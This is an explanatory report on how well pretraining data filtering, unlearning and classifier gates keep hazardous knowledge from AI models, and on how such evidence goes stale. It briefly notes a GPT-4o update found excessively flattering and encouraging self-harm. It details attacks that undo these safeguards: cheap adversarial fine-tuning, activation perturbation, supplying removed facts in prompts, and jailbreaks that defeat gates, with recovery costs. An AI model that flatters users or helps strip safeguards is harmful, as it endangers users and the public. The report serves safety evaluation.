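# Point-in-time and continuous assurance for knowledge removal and classifier gates in AI models

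## What do removal and gating each promise, and how can evidence for them go out of date?

A large language model learns most of what it knows by training on a very large collection of documents. This knowledge is held in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Because the documents cover nearly everything people write about, a general model can pick up knowledge that would help someone do serious harm, for instance in biology, chemistry or computer security. A developer who wants to release such a model has to explain why people will not be able to misuse that knowledge. Developers commonly say either that the model lacks the knowledge, because they kept it out or deleted it, or that the model may have it but a filter around the model blocks hazardous questions and answers.

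A developer building a chemistry assistant for students might want to restrict one topic, and could do so in two ways. The developer could remove every document on that topic from the training data, so the assistant never learns it. Or the developer could train the assistant on everything and add a separate classifier that reads each question and each draft answer and blocks those that touch on the topic. A student who wants help balancing an equation would notice no difference between the two versions.

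### The two promises

Knowledge removal is any method meant to leave a model without a body of hazardous knowledge. Pretraining data filtering, which produced the first chemistry assistant, removes documents on the subject before the model is trained on them. Unlearning is further training of a finished model to delete or suppress knowledge it already has. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe a "gold standard" for both, which is that restoring the capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. They add that researchers dispute whether any published unlearning method truly removes knowledge from the weights.

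No developer can promise that a removed capability can't be restored. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that enough fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. The promise should therefore be that no attacker within a stated budget of computing, data, skill and money can get the capability, above a stated level, out of the model. This covers both elicitation, which is any technique for getting a model to show the most it can do, and adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training by an attacker to bring the capability back.

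Reviewers have to translate an attack budget measured in training steps into money and skill before they can learn much from it about attackers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Ignorance* that models with filtered training data resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. But Casper and colleagues observe that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody has established whether collecting the training text is a serious obstacle.

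A classifier gate checks inputs or outputs and blocks hazardous ones. It is either a separate model or a probe that reads the main model's internal activity. The promise of a gate is that attackers within a stated budget will rarely get a hazardous answer past it, and that the provider will find and close any breach. The promise allows for some breaches because every classifier misses some attacks.

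Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could put numbers on both parts. Their attacker is a novice with less than $30,000. Suppose he can put *Q* useful requests a day to an unguarded assistant and needs *r* of them answered. Without safeguards that takes *r*/*Q* days. With safeguards it takes *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*), where *E*(*r*) is the time he spends evading them. To estimate *E*(*r*), the developer hires a red team, people with permission to attack the system, and records how long they need for each request they get through. If the attacker needs 200 answers at 20 a day, the unguarded project takes ten days. If evasion costs him another ninety, it takes a hundred, and many people who would have tried will give up. (The figures of 200, 20 and ninety are only illustrations.)

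For the second part, Clymer and colleagues assume that the developer corrects the deployment within one month of seeing risk climb towards the limit. They tested this assumption in a simulation where a universal jailbreak, a single method of evasion that works across many different harmful requests, suddenly defeats all the safeguards. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the limit, so a month was fast enough. They call the month arbitrary and concede that it would be too slow wherever an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days. The promise of a gate therefore depends on how quickly an organisation reacts as well as on how well a classifier sorts text. The promise of removal does not depend on reaction time, because it is a claim about one set of weights that is either true or false.

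### Who holds the weights

A hosted model runs on its provider's machines, and users reach it over a network. An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), people can use and change such a model without oversight or control by the developer.

Casper and colleagues call external filters trivial to disable for anyone who has the model, so a gate cannot be relied on once the weights are public. If the developer of the second chemistry assistant publishes its weights, whoever downloads them gets everything the assistant learned about the restricted topic and can run it without the classifier. Publishing the classifier with the weights is still useful. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written at Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note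 that such add-ons prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers.

Whether a developer can repair a model also depends on how it was released. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, which the company cannot roll back in the same way. A developer can publish a corrected version of an open-weight model, but an attacker will keep the old copy, and Tse and colleagues say the correction helps only where downstream users choose to adopt it.

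Removal, by contrast, travels with the weights, and so it carries most of the argument for an open release. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), removing harmful examples from training data can prevent adversarial fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences that developers add after training, possibly at some cost to useful capabilities. But an open release also makes the stated budget harder to choose. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker:

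- ordinary users, who rely on off-the-shelf tools and do not modify weights
- skilled developers with a single machine
- professional teams
- actors with resources comparable to a model developer's

One release reaches all four, and a single professional team can strip the safeguards and republish the model for ordinary users to download. The budget for an open-weight model should therefore match the most capable group that might plausibly share its modified version, because a budget based on the typical user would be too low.

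In practice, the distinction between hosted and open models is less clear. Some providers let customers fine-tune hosted models, and Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards this way. Someone who steals a hosted model's weights has the same access as someone who downloaded them, which is why Shah and colleagues pair their monitoring plans with security for the weights.

### What can change after a test

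Evidence goes out of date most obviously when the system changes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant. Today's models don't learn from their conversations, so users get the same model that evaluators tested. If the assistant instead updated its weights with every correction from a user, the test report would soon describe a model that no longer exists. According to the essay, frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale. Ordinary updates have the same effect in larger steps. Tse and colleagues want developers to re-test the affected components after any material change in training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or release mode. For a gate, the list should also include a new version of the classifier, a looser blocking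 threshold, and a stronger model behind the same classifier.

The Oxford essay also says that the evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next update. This needs qualifying, because the developer can still change the rest of the system while the weights are frozen, for instance by adding a search tool or loosening a gate's threshold. Even if the whole system stays as it was on the day of the test, two other kinds of change happen outside it.

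Evidence can go out of date when attackers' methods improve or their resources grow. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) surveyed techniques such as better prompting, tool use and scaffolding (software that organises a model's work into steps). Most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some improved them more than a twentyfold increase would have. The fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. The survey is old for this field and ran no new experiments, but such techniques can still improve performance. Shah and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which researchers raised scores on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times through tool use, step-by-step reasoning and similar aids. Attackers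 can also become more capable by having more money or more people.

The other is in the surroundings: the tools, public data and prices available to an attacker, and the difficulty of every step to harm that does not involve the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it in the prompt, for instance through a search tool. So if a clear review article on the restricted topic appears next year, a user can give it to the first chemistry assistant and ask for an explanation, even though the assistant has learned nothing new. A developer who adds a search tool changes the system and knows when that happened, but if a user attaches one to a downloaded copy, nobody else may ever know. Clymer and colleagues raise a related point about gates, that the steps to harm that don't involve AI may become easier, so that the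 same leaked answer does more damage.

A model's surroundings can also improve. Tse and colleagues count society's resilience as one of the four dimensions of risk, and give mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders as an example. They conclude that the same capability can be within the acceptable limit or over it, depending on the society that receives it.

### False claims and stale evidence

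Let *c*(*t*) be the lowest cost, at date *t*, of getting useful knowledge of the restricted topic out of the first chemistry assistant. The removal claim is that *c*(*t*) is greater than the budget *B*. *c*(*t*) depends on the weights, the known methods, the available data and the price of computing. Suppose *B* is $10,000 and the cheapest route on release day costs $40,000. If that cost halves every year, it reaches $10,000 after two years, and the claim is then false even though nobody has changed the weights. The yearly halving is invented, and real costs may not fall so smoothly. *c*(*t*) could stay level for three years and then drop sharply on the day someone publishes a better method. It is unlikely to rise again, because attackers do not forget published methods.

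A developer could avoid this by making a narrower claim, such as "This attack, on this data, for 10,000 steps, did not restore the capability." That claim will stay true, but it describes only one experiment. A reviewer assessing the risk of misuse needs to know whether attackers could restore the capability using a different method.

A false claim and stale evidence are separate problems, though people often confuse them. A claim is false when an attacker within the budget can get the capability out, whether or not anyone has noticed. Evidence is stale when the test behind the claim no longer covers the methods, tools and prices that attackers have now. If the developer tests the chemistry assistant in 2026 and never again, the claim may well still be true in 2029, but the old test is a poor reason to believe it. Even a test that ended last week can support a false claim, if the red team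 missed a method that some attacker already uses. Stale evidence calls for a new test, while a false claim calls for action, which on a hosted model can mean a patch or a withdrawal. For released weights, Tse and colleagues can recommend only responses elsewhere in the ecosystem, because the release is irreversible.

Shah and colleagues warn that a technique discovered after release may reveal that the developer released the model without sufficient safeguards. The budget offers a reasonable way to decide whether the removal claim was false all along or became false on the day of the discovery, provided it includes the cost of finding the method. Before publication, an attacker would have had to pay for the research, perhaps far more than $10,000, but afterwards he can use the method for free. On that reading, the claim was true at release and later became false. If a modest effort would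 have found the method, the claim was already false at release and the test was too weak.

### Two kinds of assurance

Point-in-time assurance is confidence based on tests that someone finished by a given date and has not repeated. Continuous assurance is confidence based on evidence that people collect and act on throughout deployment. Acting on the evidence is essential, since a log of suspicious requests that nobody reads gives no assurance. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that meets this definition. Its red team keeps searching for new jailbreaks after release and buys them where it can, and every 24 hours the developer retrains its classifiers on what the team finds. Clymer and colleagues describe the whole argument as "an ongoing process rather than a one-time certification". A developer who tests at intervals can come close to continuous assurance, but has to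 estimate how far the safeguards might weaken between tests, and should estimate cautiously.

Removal usually goes with point-in-time assurance and gating with continuous assurance, mostly for practical reasons. The provider of a gate sees attacks arrive and can change the classifier the same day, whereas the developer of an open-weight model sees no traffic and has nothing to update. But neither safeguard requires this pairing. A provider can test a gate thoroughly before launch, publish a good result and then move the staff to other work. Two years later, the classifier could still be running on every request with only the pre-launch test as evidence that it works.

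Removal can also be retested over a long period, since anyone can attack an open-weight model again with the newest public methods, without needing permission. Tse and colleagues add indirect sources of evidence: patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, checks on modified versions that people share publicly, and shared incident reports. So far developers seem to do much less than this. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Retesting cannot restore the protection, however. If a new attack in 2028 recovers the restricted topic for $5,000, the developer can warn the sites that host the model, alert those who defend against the harm in question, and hold back the next release, but it cannot change the copies already downloaded.

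## What does a removal test show on the day of release?

For an open-weight model, a removal claim depends heavily on the tests done before release. A low score on hazardous questions is hard to interpret by itself, because the model may never have learned the topic, or may have learned it and no longer show it. The difference matters because an attacker can usually restore suppressed knowledge with far less effort than it takes to teach a model something new. Which case is more likely depends on how the developer removed the knowledge.

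### How developers remove knowledge

To filter pretraining data, the developer must sort hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter has to use little compute on each one. A list of forbidden words uses almost none but flags many harmless pages, while a classifier that reads each document makes fewer such mistakes but uses more compute. If the developer later finds a fault in the filter, the only full remedy is to retrain the model from scratch.

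The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, adjusts a trained model's parameters to make it worse at predicting hazardous text, but this can ruin the rest of the model. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared nine unlearning methods on several open-weight models, including Alibaba's Qwen3.5, in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*. Gradient ascent lowered Qwen3.5's score on hazardous biology questions to 25%, the score expected from guessing, but its score on school mathematics also fell, from 86% to zero. A removal test therefore has to include harmless subjects too, or a broken model will pass it.

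More careful methods change the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) trains the model so that hazardous text produces activity in a fixed random direction, while harmless text produces nearly the same activity as before. In the same comparison, RMU cut the hazardous biology score from 83% to 44% and left general knowledge intact. Circuit breaking similarly pushes the activity for hazardous text away from what it was, so the model can no longer process such text properly.

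Another approach is to confine what a model learns about the topic to certain parameters and then delete those parameters. The gradient is the set of changes to the parameters calculated at each training step, and gradient routing blocks some of these changes depending on what the text is about. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud and colleagues (2024) added extra neurons to a small model with 28 million parameters, directed what it learned from the chosen text into them, and then deleted them. The method did especially well when only some of the documents were labelled. A filter misses the unlabelled ones in that case. Filtering with complete labels still gave the most resistance to retraining.

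*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025) refined this into selective gradient masking, which also reserves part of the model for the unwanted topic. The researchers tried to remove biology and compared their method with two filters, one that dropped only biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and earth science. At equal performance on the remaining subjects, their models were worse at predicting biology text than models trained on the filtered data.

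Both methods require training from scratch. Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to finished models with a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Their method, REX, adds eight new experts to every layer and trains the model further, so that hazardous text changes only the new experts and general text changes only the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model. A Qwen3.5 model scored 81% on hazardous biology with the new experts and 32% without them.

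On another model, Intern-S2, however, REX relied mostly on its ordinary unlearning step, RMU. Deleting the new experts lowered the score only from 79% to 64%, and RMU then lowered it to 30%.

Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) interleaved gradient ascent with normal pretraining on a filtered collection, using medical text as a harmless stand-in. After this training, an attacker needed over twenty times as much medical text as after filtering alone to make a billion-parameter model predict such text as well as an unfiltered one.

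### How *Deep Ignorance* built its models

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford released *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025 and later published it at the machine-learning conference ICLR. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, all with the same design and the same amount of text (550 billion tokens), so any difference in the models' knowledge should come from the filtering.

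Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model extracted from most of a set of 24,453 scientific papers on subjects related to biological threats. Any document with two or more of these terms goes to the second stage, a small classifier that determines whether to remove it. Only about 8% of the 410 million web documents contained that many terms, so the classifier had relatively little to process. Building and running both stages added 0.83% to the computing needed for training, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end graphics processors.

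O'Brien and colleagues mainly report on two versions. The "strong filter" removes everything the blocklist flags, without using the classifier. In their tests the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but when the test set included ordinary web pages, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. The "weak filter" uses the blocklist alone for the first 500 billion tokens and both the blocklist and the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contain a larger share of scientific writing.

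### Benchmark questions

The easiest test is to ask the model questions. WMDP-Bio is a public set of about 1,270 multiple-choice questions that experts wrote as a safe proxy for knowledge useful in biological attacks. A model can score well above chance on it without knowing much biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models scored between 50% and 55% when they saw only the answer options.

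O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two cleaner versions. For the first, called Robust, they dropped the 405 questions that all three models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, called Cloze, they measured how probable the model found each answer separately, without showing the options together, and counted the most probable as its choice. They had to drop 197 questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", which left 1,076.

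| Model | WMDP-Bio Robust | WMDP-Bio Cloze | Average of four general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

On the Cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the Robust version, they scored about ten points above chance, either because some knowledge got through the filter or because the cleaned questions still contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filtered models scored lower only because the filter had removed practice with multiple-choice questions. They gave the unfiltered model and a filtered one extra training on nearly 100,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both improved by about two points and the gap between them remained, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

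A low benchmark score shows that an ordinary user will not get the tested facts by asking for them directly, but it is weak evidence about whether the model has knowledge that it does not show.

In the same month, Anthropic published a filtering experiment that ran only this kind of test. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every training document for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed the documents above a threshold. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the advantage over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction that Anthropic reported.

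By the same measure, the filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed between 42% and 50% of the advantage on the Robust questions and at least 84% on the Cloze version. The comparison is rough because the models and the questions differ. Also, Anthropic's unfiltered model had learned little of the material, so the experiment provides little evidence about filtering a model that would otherwise have learned the subject well.

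Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in the harmless abilities they measured, including the chemistry and biology questions closest to the filtered topic. However, they chose the threshold from a range of settings with different trade-offs, and a developer who picks a setting after seeing the results may get a figure that is slightly too favorable. They did not measure how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse by fine-tuning or prompting, and left that for later work.

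Chen and colleagues' experiment also shows why a developer has to test the trained model as well as the filter. A large model with written instructions was the best classifier on synthetic test documents. But when they added it as a second check on what the small classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

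### Prompting attacks and internal perturbation

A user who can only send text to a model may still get more out of it with a better prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts containing sixteen worked examples, and prompts that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. The filtered models resisted the optimised prompts better, on average, than models with circuit breaking, but they did worse against the worked examples. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it resist the worked examples too. A model that passes such tests is unlikely to reveal the knowledge to users with similar prompts and no access to the weights, but a cleverer prompt might still draw it out.

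Someone who has the weights can also perturb the model's internal activity while it is running. This takes much less computing than a long fine-tuning run and adds hardly any new knowledge, so it is a good way to find knowledge that is present but blocked. These perturbations worked surprisingly well against the filtered models on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the Cloze version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing among options from the perturbation. If they are right, the multiple-choice score alone would have overstated how much knowledge the filter left behind.

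### Harmless fine-tuning

People who download a model often fine-tune it for ordinary purposes, such as answering questions about a company's products. If that restores the hazardous knowledge, the developer has a problem even if no one attacks the model. Harmless fine-tuning also tests removal more cleanly than training on hazardous text does, because harmless text doesn't contain the removed knowledge. If the score mostly recovers, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along.

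When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working. Jin and colleagues found the same weakness in RMU. They fine-tuned an RMU-treated Qwen3.5 on 250 million tokens of general instructions, with the life-science material removed, and its hazardous biology score rose from 44% to 78%, close to the original model's 83%. A developer who ran only the benchmark, without fine-tuning the model first, would have seen only the 44%.

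REX held up better in this comparison, rising from 32% to 43% on Qwen3.5. On Intern-S2, where RMU had done most of the removal, it rose from 30% to 55%. But Jin and colleagues put the extra experts back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so that anything the model learned about the topic would go into them. A developer can do this before release. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts, so these figures don't show what fine-tuning that version would do.

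### Adversarial fine-tuning

In the strongest of these tests, the researchers play an attacker who has both the weights and relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the same collection of papers they had used to build the filter, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran four of these attacks with two kinds of fine-tuning, and the attacks took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. By their count, the longest attack in ten earlier studies of this kind ran for 3,000 steps, and four of the studies stopped at 20 steps or fewer.

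Every model improved, but O'Brien and colleagues write that the filtered models still did noticeably worse at the end than the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking alone returned to the unfiltered level after only a little training. So within this budget and with these attacks, filtering kept part of its effect, while circuit breaking lost nearly all of it.

Adversarial fine-tuning alone can't show whether an attacker has recovered old knowledge or taught the model something new. This hardly matters for the risk of misuse, since a capable model is equally dangerous either way. The distinction does matter for the gold standard of Shah and colleagues, which compares restoring a capability with creating it in a model that never had it. A well-filtered model is close to such a model, yet it began to improve within hours of training on two processors, probably because it had already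 learned general biology and lacked only the specialist part. Even after perfect removal, a capability may therefore take only modest effort to restore if the developer keeps the neighbouring subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false information, in addition to filtering. They had another language model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the last phase of training. When they then attacked these models by fine-tuning, the multiple-choice scores rose slightly more slowly, but the false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. In several other tests, the scores on hazardous biology went up. Incorrect papers shouldn't teach correct facts, so O'Brien and colleagues think the models became familiar enough with the language of biology to guess better.

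These findings apply to factual knowledge and may not extend to bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from another group, which had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and prompts with worked examples succeeded against it more often than against the unfiltered one. They hypothesise that this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question but can pick up a toxic style from almost anything.

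### Supplying the missing knowledge

All the tests so far measure what knowledge is in the weights. To measure how well a model can use knowledge from its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write one multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. The "closed-book" prompt contains only the question, and the "open-book" prompt also contains the abstract with the answer.

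The filtered models did little better than guessing on closed-book questions, but they came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to understand text about them. Models that combined filtering with circuit breaking did badly even with the answer in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts the processing of any text on the topic, wherever it comes from.

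O'Brien and colleagues then combined the attacks, fine-tuning the models first and giving them the abstracts afterwards. No defence resisted, including the two methods used together. This isn't surprising, since fine-tuning undoes circuit breaking and the abstracts supply what filtering took out. A developer who tests each attack separately can therefore overestimate how well a combined safeguard will work.

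The open-book result is more serious the more the model adds to the text. O'Brien and colleagues argue that an attacker who can find the information with a search tool could have read it himself, so the model's help is limited. This is convincing for a single fact in a clear abstract, but less so if he needs help understanding a difficult paper or combining information from many sources. Their questions don't test those cases, because each can be answered from one abstract.

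### Reading a recovery curve

A recovery curve plots a model's score on the removed topic against the amount of adversarial fine-tuning. Let *s*ₘ(*b*) be the score after an attacker applies an amount *b* of fine-tuning with method *m*, and let *θ* be the score at which the capability counts as restored. The amount needed to restore the capability with that method, *c*ₘ, is the smallest *b* at which *s*ₘ(*b*) reaches *θ*. The removal claim is about *c*, the lowest *c*ₘ among all the methods an attacker could use.

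If one method reaches *θ* for $80, *c* is at most $80, and a claim that the model withstands an attacker with $1,000 is false. If every tested method is still below *θ* after $80, each of them costs more than $80, but *c* may be lower because the developer may have missed a cheaper method. To base a removal claim on failed attacks, the developer has to argue that the untried methods wouldn't do much better.

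The result also depends on *θ*. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 43%, the filtered one 34%, and the longest attack brings the filtered one up to 40% (an invented figure). A developer who sets *θ* at 43% will report that the capability did not return, but a reviewer who thinks an attacker could already use a model that scores 38% will say that it did. A developer who chooses *θ* before the test can't be suspected of adjusting it to suit the result.

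O'Brien and colleagues present the curve in *Deep Ignorance* as evidence of resistance, because they count a filtered model as resistant if its score stays below the baseline after the attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) present it as the amount of training needed to regain the lost performance, which is up to 10,000 steps and costs less than $100 by their estimate.

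Recovery is hard to judge partly because the unfiltered model also improved when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned it. A filtered model could therefore reach the unfiltered model's original score, and so regain the lost performance, while the filter still kept it below the unfiltered model's new score. O'Brien and colleagues show the final scores on a graph without giving the numbers, and describe the remaining gap only as noticeable. Their account doesn't support the claim that the filtered models fully caught up with the unfiltered one. It is safer to read the $100 as the cost of the whole attack, which closed some of the gap, than as the cost of a complete recovery.

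The comparison with the original score probably matters more to an attacker, because it shows whether he has recovered what the filter removed. A gap between two fine-tuned models shows that filtering still makes a difference, but the weaker model may be good enough for his purposes.

Whichever baseline a reviewer prefers, the curve doesn't show what happens at budgets beyond its last point. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect data to be the main obstacle, though nobody has yet established this. They estimate that good text for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars; the WMDP collection and its questions cost over $200,000 to make. Their own test favored the attacker in this respect, because the benchmark's questions came from the same body of papers. An attacker with poorer text would presumably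 progress more slowly.

The test was less demanding in its methods. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their attacks as well as they could, but think other attacks would probably extract more from the models. A developer can't avoid this problem by showing that the information is absent. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that a model can hold no information about a topic at release and still learn it very quickly.

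A recovery curve also measures only what the benchmark's questions test. WMDP-Bio covers facts related to biological threats, but someone who wants to cause harm would also need practical skill, planning and materials. A model could regain its score and still be of little practical help, or fail the questions and be useful in ways they don't cover. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also modest. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the original benchmark, whereas the unmodified Qwen3.5 scores 83%. A more capable model might work out missing facts from what it knows of related subjects, or learn them from fewer examples. Tests on a 6.9-billion-parameter model can't show whether it would, so a developer who filters the data for a much stronger model needs a new curve for that model.

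## Why does removal evidence weaken afterwards?

A recovery curve can also go out of date for the model it describes, because the computing, data, skill and money needed to bring the capability back can fall after release. Researchers can find a better attack, computing and skill can get cheaper, a search tool can supply the facts that a filter removed, and general techniques for getting more out of a model can improve. There is far more published evidence about attacks and the resources they need than about search tools or these general techniques.

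### Better attack methods

Later tests have repeatedly overturned claims about unlearning. In March 2024 Li and colleagues published RMU, the unlearning method described in the previous section, together with the WMDP questions. They reported that RMU brought scores on hazardous questions close to guessing, left general knowledge nearly intact and withstood optimised prompts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, published six months later, Łucki and colleagues recovered most of the hazardous capability. Earlier work had reported some of their attacks as ineffective, but these attacks succeeded when applied more carefully. Fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subject also recovered most of the capability.

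This suggested that the knowledge had never left the weights. Deeb and Roger tested that directly in October 2024, in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to a set of facts that give no clue to one another, then retrained the model on only some of them. It regained 88% of its original accuracy on the rest. Since the retraining text didn't contain those facts, the model must have kept them. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning is more ambiguous because the model may learn the facts again from the retraining text.

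Other groups tried to make safeguards that would survive fine-tuning. RepNoise appeared in May 2024 and TAR in August, and TAR's developers claimed that attackers could not remove its protection with hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. In December, Qi and colleagues broke both in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, using attacks much like the developers' own. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black describe the differences as minor adjustments to the settings.

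In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (February 2025), Che and colleagues ran eleven attacks against the leading removal methods and found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning. In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that several hundred steps or fewer were consistently enough to undo existing tamper-resistance techniques.

Most of these claims lasted between four and seven months. The models had not changed in that time and most of the attacks needed no new invention, so the delay mainly shows how long it took for someone other than the inventors to test the method hard, rather than how fast the protection decayed. The claims were probably false from the start, so a reviewer should be more doubtful of a new method that only its inventors have attacked than of an older one that several hostile groups have failed to break.

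The situation in 2026 is not much better for methods applied after training. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from several capable open-weight models. Those safeguards were trained refusals, which are easier to undo than knowledge removal. But she is also unsure whether anyone will ever build tamper-resistant safeguards.

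Methods that act during pretraining have held up better. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM, a successor to gradient routing that the company developed with the research firm AE Studio. GRAM collects what a model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can delete or leave in place for trusted users. When the researchers retrained their models on a small amount of hazardous text, GRAM resisted relearning it about as well as data filtering, while a small amount of fine-tuning undid an unlearning method applied after training. These results are preliminary. The largest model had 5 billion parameters, the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, and Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model. Even so, a developer who publishes weights in 2026 cannot sensibly base a removal claim on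 unlearning alone, and filtering and related methods are stronger candidates.

### What it costs to undo a filter

In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the University of Oxford and other institutions published the most detailed account of what it takes to undo a filter. They studied protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences as a chatbot learns from text, and which biologists use to predict how proteins behave. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), some developers have cited filtering to justify releasing weights openly, so the filter's durability matters a good deal for these models.

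Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens. Their widest filter dropped all viral proteins and their close relatives in other organisms, 4.8% of the collection. The narrowest dropped only proteins from viruses that infect humans, or 0.11%. They tested whether each model could fill in a hidden amino acid and predict both the effect of a mutation and which parts of a folded protein touch.

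The filter took away more from the larger models because the unfiltered models improved faster with size on viral proteins. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. As the models grew from 8 million parameters to 3 billion, agreement on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for the unfiltered models and by 0.071 for those trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two kinds of model improved almost equally, by 0.232 and 0.231.

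Most of the lost ability was in one family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best. Among the families with enough test sequences to judge, retroviruses accounted for about 77% of the lost ability to fill in viral sequences at 3 billion parameters. For mutations, they were the only family where the researchers could be confident of any loss. A filter can therefore have a respectable average effect but hardly change a model's ability on some of the viruses a reviewer cares about.

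Maiwald and colleagues measured recovery by fine-tuning the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their training, until each matched the original score of an unfiltered model of the same size. The table shows the cost of recovery on the most expensive test, filling in hidden amino acids. An exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations. The researchers calculated the cost for the largest model at $4 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a high-end graphics processor, and the figures for the smaller models use the same rate.

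| Model size (parameters) | Computing to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The range for the largest model is wide because the researchers scored it at only four points during fine-tuning. Even at the upper end, recovery took less than 0.5% as many tokens as the original training. The recovery was also more than superficial. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the recovered 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one the same further training on laboratory results, the two scored within 0.001 of each other on viral proteins.

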